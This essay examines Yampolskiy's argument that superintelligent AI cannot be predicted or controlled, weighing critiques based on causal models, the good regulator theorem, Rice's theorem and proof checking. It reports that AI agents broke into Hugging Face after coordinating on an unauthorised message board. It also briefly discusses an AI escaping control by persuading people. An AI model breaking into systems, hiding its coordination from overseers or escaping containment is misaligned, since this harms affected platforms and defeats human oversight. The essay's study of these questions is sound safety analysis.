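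Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if, after something in its environment changes, an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When the system has only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1.

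Bellot and colleagues build two causal models that fit all the existing data. The table labels them A and B and lists the result of treatment 0 before that of treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the second drug | With it, model A | With it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
| 3 | 0 | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
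| 4 | 1 | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | 0 | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| Share of good results | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 anyway. They differ on the other three types because nobody has seen those patients at level 1. If the AI believes model A, it will choose treatment 1, which it expects to work 80% of the time, compared with 20% for treatment 0. If it believes model B, it will choose treatment 0, which it expects to work 80% of the time, compared with 40% for treatment 1. Its past behaviour is the same in either case, so the observer, who knows its goal, still cannot rule out either action.

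The table also shows how much data would settle the question. Types 1 and 4 give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 in the overall share of good results. The other three types make up 60% of patients and could shift this by up to 0.6 in either direction, so treatment 1's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 80% of patients had usually been at level 1, with the same success rates for each treatment, that group would give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4, and the remaining patients could shift it by at most 0.2. Treatment 1 would then be better in every model that fits the data, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

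Past behaviour therefore predicts future behaviour best when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Watching the system in several environments also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows something has changed and no one knows how, an observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have from before the change.

They also calculate how the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage changes when the observer is less sure of the AI's goal. The limit is −0.4 when the observer knows the goal exactly. Suppose instead that the AI has its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that a result the doctors measure as good has at least a 90% chance of counting as good for the AI. The limit then falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the doctors' measure relates to the AI's idea of health, the limit falls to −1, the lowest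 value possible, and past behaviour does not help. Knowing the goal therefore raises the lower limit, although it does not determine the action.

These results support Yampolskiy's claim that knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict its actions, and they do not assume that the system is smarter than the observer. They apply equally to a simple system watched by an observer with unlimited time to think. But they concern only behaviour, and an observer who could read the system's model from its internal activity might learn whether it believes A or B.

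The example also shows that, under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can be confident of the outcome only if the system understands the new environment, or can at least learn about it quickly enough. Suppose model A is true and the AI believes model B. It will choose treatment 0, expecting an 80% success rate, and only 20% of patients will do well. An observer who trusted the AI to achieve its goal would be wrong about the outcome as well as the action. A superintelligence might run a small trial first, but it could not work out the results in advance by intelligence alone.

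### Where Yampolskiy's emphasis differs

Yampolskiy accepts most of the Vingean account. He quotes Yudkowsky on the balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, and repeats Arbital's statement that people can still know some things about smarter minds. Both sides agree that people cannot foresee all of a smarter agent's exact moves in a rich domain, but can often predict something about the outcome.

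Arbital's contributors treat this as a starting point for design. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. The contributors call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and want to make it precise. In the theory they describe, a designer can make only general statements about a successor's actions, such as "any action it takes will be one that it has shown to serve the goal".

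Yampolskiy also wants researchers to find out what they can predict about intelligent machines, but he is more concerned with the steps they can't foresee. In chess, every win counts the same however the engine achieves it, but someone who asks an AI to eliminate a disease also cares what it does to people along the way.

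## From unpredictability to the claim that control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot permanently control an AI system more intelligent than they are, and that no design would let them. He deals with the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but considers a simple tic-tac-toe program fully controllable.

Yampolskiy never sets out a single argument from unpredictability to this conclusion, but separate passages of the paper supply the steps of one.

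1. People cannot model a superintelligence.
2. To control a system fully, one needs a model of it.
3. So people cannot fully control a superintelligence.
4. Where human extinction is possible, partial safety is not enough.
5. So people cannot control a superintelligence well enough to be safe.

Unpredictability supports step 1. Someone with a complete model of a system, and time to run it, could predict what the system would do. If people cannot predict a superintelligence, they have no such model. They might still have a rougher one, so whether unpredictability rules out control depends largely on how good a model is needed for control.

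Yampolskiy does not spell out how unpredictability would make control impossible. He reprints his proof of unpredictability as the seventh of fifteen entries in a list of supporting evidence, between entries on past AI failures and the limits of explanation. The paper's central proof does not involve prediction.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do them good.

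The proof concerns explicit control. Suppose the AI is given the order "Disobey!" To obey, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so explicit control can never be complete. Yampolskiy modelled this argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Delegated control fails more simply, because the AI makes the decisions instead of people. He treats the other two kinds as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

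A year later, in their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy marked this proof as not rigorous and holding only "under degenerate conditions". They point out that it would also rule out controlling any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even controlling oneself. A recruit cannot follow the order "Disobey!" either, but armies still control their soldiers. They leave the other three kinds of control for further research.

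The proof also does not depend on how intelligent the system is. The same paradox would arise with a simple voice assistant that understood the word "disobey", so the paradox cannot explain why people would lose control of AI systems when those systems become smarter than humans.

In arguing against delegated control, Yampolskiy admits that giving up control can leave someone better off. Babies looked after by much more intelligent adults do far better than babies without parents, but they are not in charge. He offers this as a warning about what humanity would be giving up. However, a baby is mostly safe even though it cannot predict its parents' actions, so an uncontrollable system is not necessarily dangerous. For an AI system to be safe in this way, someone would first have to give it the concern for people that parents usually have for their children.

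### How good a model does control need?

Step 2 rests on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that responds to changes in a system to keep some result steady, as a helmsman keeps a ship on course. Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that do this best, the simplest must be a model of the system. Yampolskiy argues that "people can't model superintelligent systems" and concludes that people can't control them.

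Brcic and Yampolskiy reply that the theorem covers only optimal control, so it does not apply to a regulator that is merely good enough. Ashby described such a regulator in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. It reacts only to errors, like a helmsman who turns the wheel when the compass shows that the ship has drifted. It can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to react to, but it can still steer well enough for the ship to reach port.

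The word "model" also implies more detail than the theorem requires. The survey describes the regulator as an image of the system "under a homomorphism", a mapping that can combine many states into one. A helmsman's picture of the ship may have only three states (too far left, too far right and on course) and leave out the engine and the waves. Yampolskiy quotes a summary in which the regulator is "isomorphic" to the system, which would mean the two match in every detail.

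The chess novice in Arbital's example has this rougher kind of control. The novice can't foresee a program's moves but knows it won't upset the board. The novice can keep the pieces standing and end the game by switching off the computer, without a model of how the program plays. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as the ability to influence a system so that the world ends up in a set of states one wants. By that definition, the novice controls everything except the result of the game.

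A superintelligence that could send messages might escape this control by persuading someone to leave the computer on. Steering by error also fails when the errors are too large to correct. A helmsman can recover from a few degrees of drift but not from hitting a rock. The theorem therefore doesn't establish step 2, but someone who wants to control a superintelligence without a good model of it needs some other assurance that they could recover from the first serious mistake.

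Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, use the same theorem against people who would settle for probable safety. They argue that anything able to control an advanced AI without a proof that the AI is safe would have to share its structure. The controller would be as complex as the AI and might need to be predicted just as much. This argument also assumes that the controller must be optimal and its model fully detailed.

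### Whether partial safety is enough

Yampolskiy writes that for risks to human existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this cannot be right, since a 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 50% chance. He seems to agree, because he ends the paper by saying that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts".

The claim that control is impossible makes more sense as a claim about keeping control over time. In an interview recorded on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy compared the search for a controllable superintelligence to the search for perpetual motion. He said builders would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however much it improved and whoever attacked it.

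Any constant risk of disaster, however small, leads to disaster eventually. If a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction every year, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

But the risk need not be constant. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total risk over all time would be less than 2%. People would never be perfectly safe, but they would have a more than 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. Yampolskiy expects the opposite, because he thinks that every safety mechanism will eventually fail and that each repair brings new weaknesses. This is a forecast about engineering that he does not prove.

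### Rice's theorem and programs built to be predictable

Other support for Yampolskiy's conclusion comes from computer science. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this to other properties of a program's behaviour. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), an early version of which Yampolskiy quotes.

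1. Suppose some procedure can tell, for any program, whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, harms someone.
3. The new program is harmful if P stops, and harmless if P runs forever.
4. The procedure could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, writing for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accept the mathematics but not the conclusion that nobody can make a superintelligence safe. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers need to know about the particular program they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every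 mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

Engineers could also use a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe, and rejects all others, including many harmless ones. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the checker does not have to classify every program correctly. However, it might reject every program capable enough to be useful.

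Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own operation, so that proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. Sevilla and Burden respond that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. They add that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, and that this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the ability to run any program is a natural part of high intelligence, and note that language models with external memory already have it. They put the burden on AI developers to show that they can build highly intelligent systems without this ability.

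A system can run a program without acting on the output, so the ability to run programs does not by itself make the system dangerous. But CSER's reply concedes that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting it, and that unintended consequences are "a great potential source of risk".

Other safety researchers had made the point about particular programs before, and Yampolskiy answered it in 2020. He grants that it is correct in theory, but thinks that people who design for safety are unlikely to build the first general AI. He writes that a major machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, and so estimates that about 1% of researchers work on safety. Even if they were ten times as productive as the others, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. That leaves a 91%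 chance that humanity will have to deal with what he calls an "arbitrary" AI.

Workshop attendance is a weak basis for such a number. The calculation assumes that every researcher is equally likely to succeed, but a few well-funded companies are far more likely to succeed than everyone else. Neglecting safety also doesn't make a system arbitrary in the sense of Rice's theorem, because its builders still chose its structure and training.

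The way developers now build AI gives Yampolskiy a better reason for doubt. Sevilla and Burden's examples, such as a verified operating system, are programs that people wrote so that they could understand them. Developers of a neural network write the training procedure, which sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Even a very safety-conscious company does not design those numbers one by one. In any case, an estimate of who will build the first system cannot show that control is impossible, only that people may fail to achieve it.

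### Checking instead of predicting

In his interview on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that if people cannot predict what a system is capable of, "you can't really verify that it's going to be safe", or even test it properly. He gave the example of a program that books flights, whose developers can test whether it ever picks a departure later than the date the traveller has to arrive. But no one, he argued, could draw up such tests for a system that discovers new physics.

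The example counts against the claim that testing requires prediction, because the developers can test the program without knowing which flight it will choose. They only need a rule that every acceptable flight must satisfy and a way to check it, and in the case of new physics they lack the rule.

Mathematicians now often check results that nobody could have predicted. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, in practice with software such as Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is intractable.

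In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones experts had been using. Apparently no human had yet understood the proof, but it came with a version that Lean had checked.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take more than 200 days without a break. Users can rely on Lean's verdict without reading those lines, as long as they trust the checker and know exactly which statement it checked.

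A superintelligence might similarly have to submit a proof that each action was safe before it could act. Nobody would need to foresee the action or follow the reasoning behind it. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier version of this proposal, which critics call elegant but computationally intractable. The larger difficulty is that "safe" has no formal definition. The Unique Games Conjecture is about exactly defined mathematical objects, but to state formally that an action is safe, someone would have to define harm and describe how the action affects the world, including how people would respond. If the definition left out some kind of harm, an action could be disastrous even with a valid proof that it was safe.

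Some narrower properties can be stated formally. For example, engineers can prove that a program never writes to a certain part of a computer's memory, whatever else it does. But such proofs would cover only the software, and a system allowed to talk to people could still do harm through those people.

### Whether knowing the goals would be enough

People could also rely on the system's goals instead of predicting its actions, as Deep Blue's programmers did in Arbital's account. If people knew that a superintelligence shared their goals, perhaps they could let it choose how to achieve them.

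Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this argument "intriguing but fallacious". They agree that safety does not require a prediction of every action. But someone still has to predict whether the system's behaviour will tend towards acceptable outcomes, and they argue that appealing to its goals assumes the answer. They consider what a goal might be on different theories:

- A goal may be a summary of what a system tends to do, as when someone says that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. To know that an AI system doesn't want to hurt people, one would then already have to know that it tends not to.
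- A goal may be something that a system learns in training. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may want to solve mazes, or it may want the ground to be red. Given a pot of red paint outside the maze, it might start painting the ground.
- A goal may be something that engineers write into the system. The two authors accept that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but see no prospect of general AI built in this way.

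Deep Blue's goal was of this last kind, so its programmers could be confident that it would try to win. The objection is serious for systems that learn their goals, but it concerns how people could find out those goals and does not show that knowing them would be useless. If researchers could read a system's goals from its internal activity, as they have read some of Leela's planned chess moves, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour. To predict its actions, they would still need to know what the system believes, since a known goal can fit opposite choices, as Bellot and colleagues showed.

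Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give their own argument for unpredictability. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. But if a simple procedure could predict whether an AI system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result before deciding. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

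A chess program that considers only legal moves is a problem for the first premise. Before the program starts to calculate, anyone can be certain that it will choose a legal move, without knowing which one. A program able to inspect its own code could be certain of this too. A safety procedure might likewise establish that a system will stay within certain limits and leave everything else undecided. The two authors accept that their argument does not rule out merely probable predictions, because people make these about themselves all the time. One of them can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it first.

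### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

Yampolskiy counts the incident as a success for his forecasts. He told The Great Simplification that he had published work in 2012 on how AI would escape from any confinement, and that "our predictions were spot on". This is compatible with the unpredictability thesis, because he predicted a kind of behaviour. He did not name the target or foresee the message board in that work. One escape is evidence that developers' present methods can fail, but it does not confirm that AI will escape from any confinement.

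A developer who had taken the forecast seriously could have limited what the agents could reach and watched for unauthorised communication, without predicting which weakness they would exploit. Those precautions might also have failed. But Yampolskiy's successful forecast makes it harder to argue that people cannot prepare for what they cannot predict exactly.
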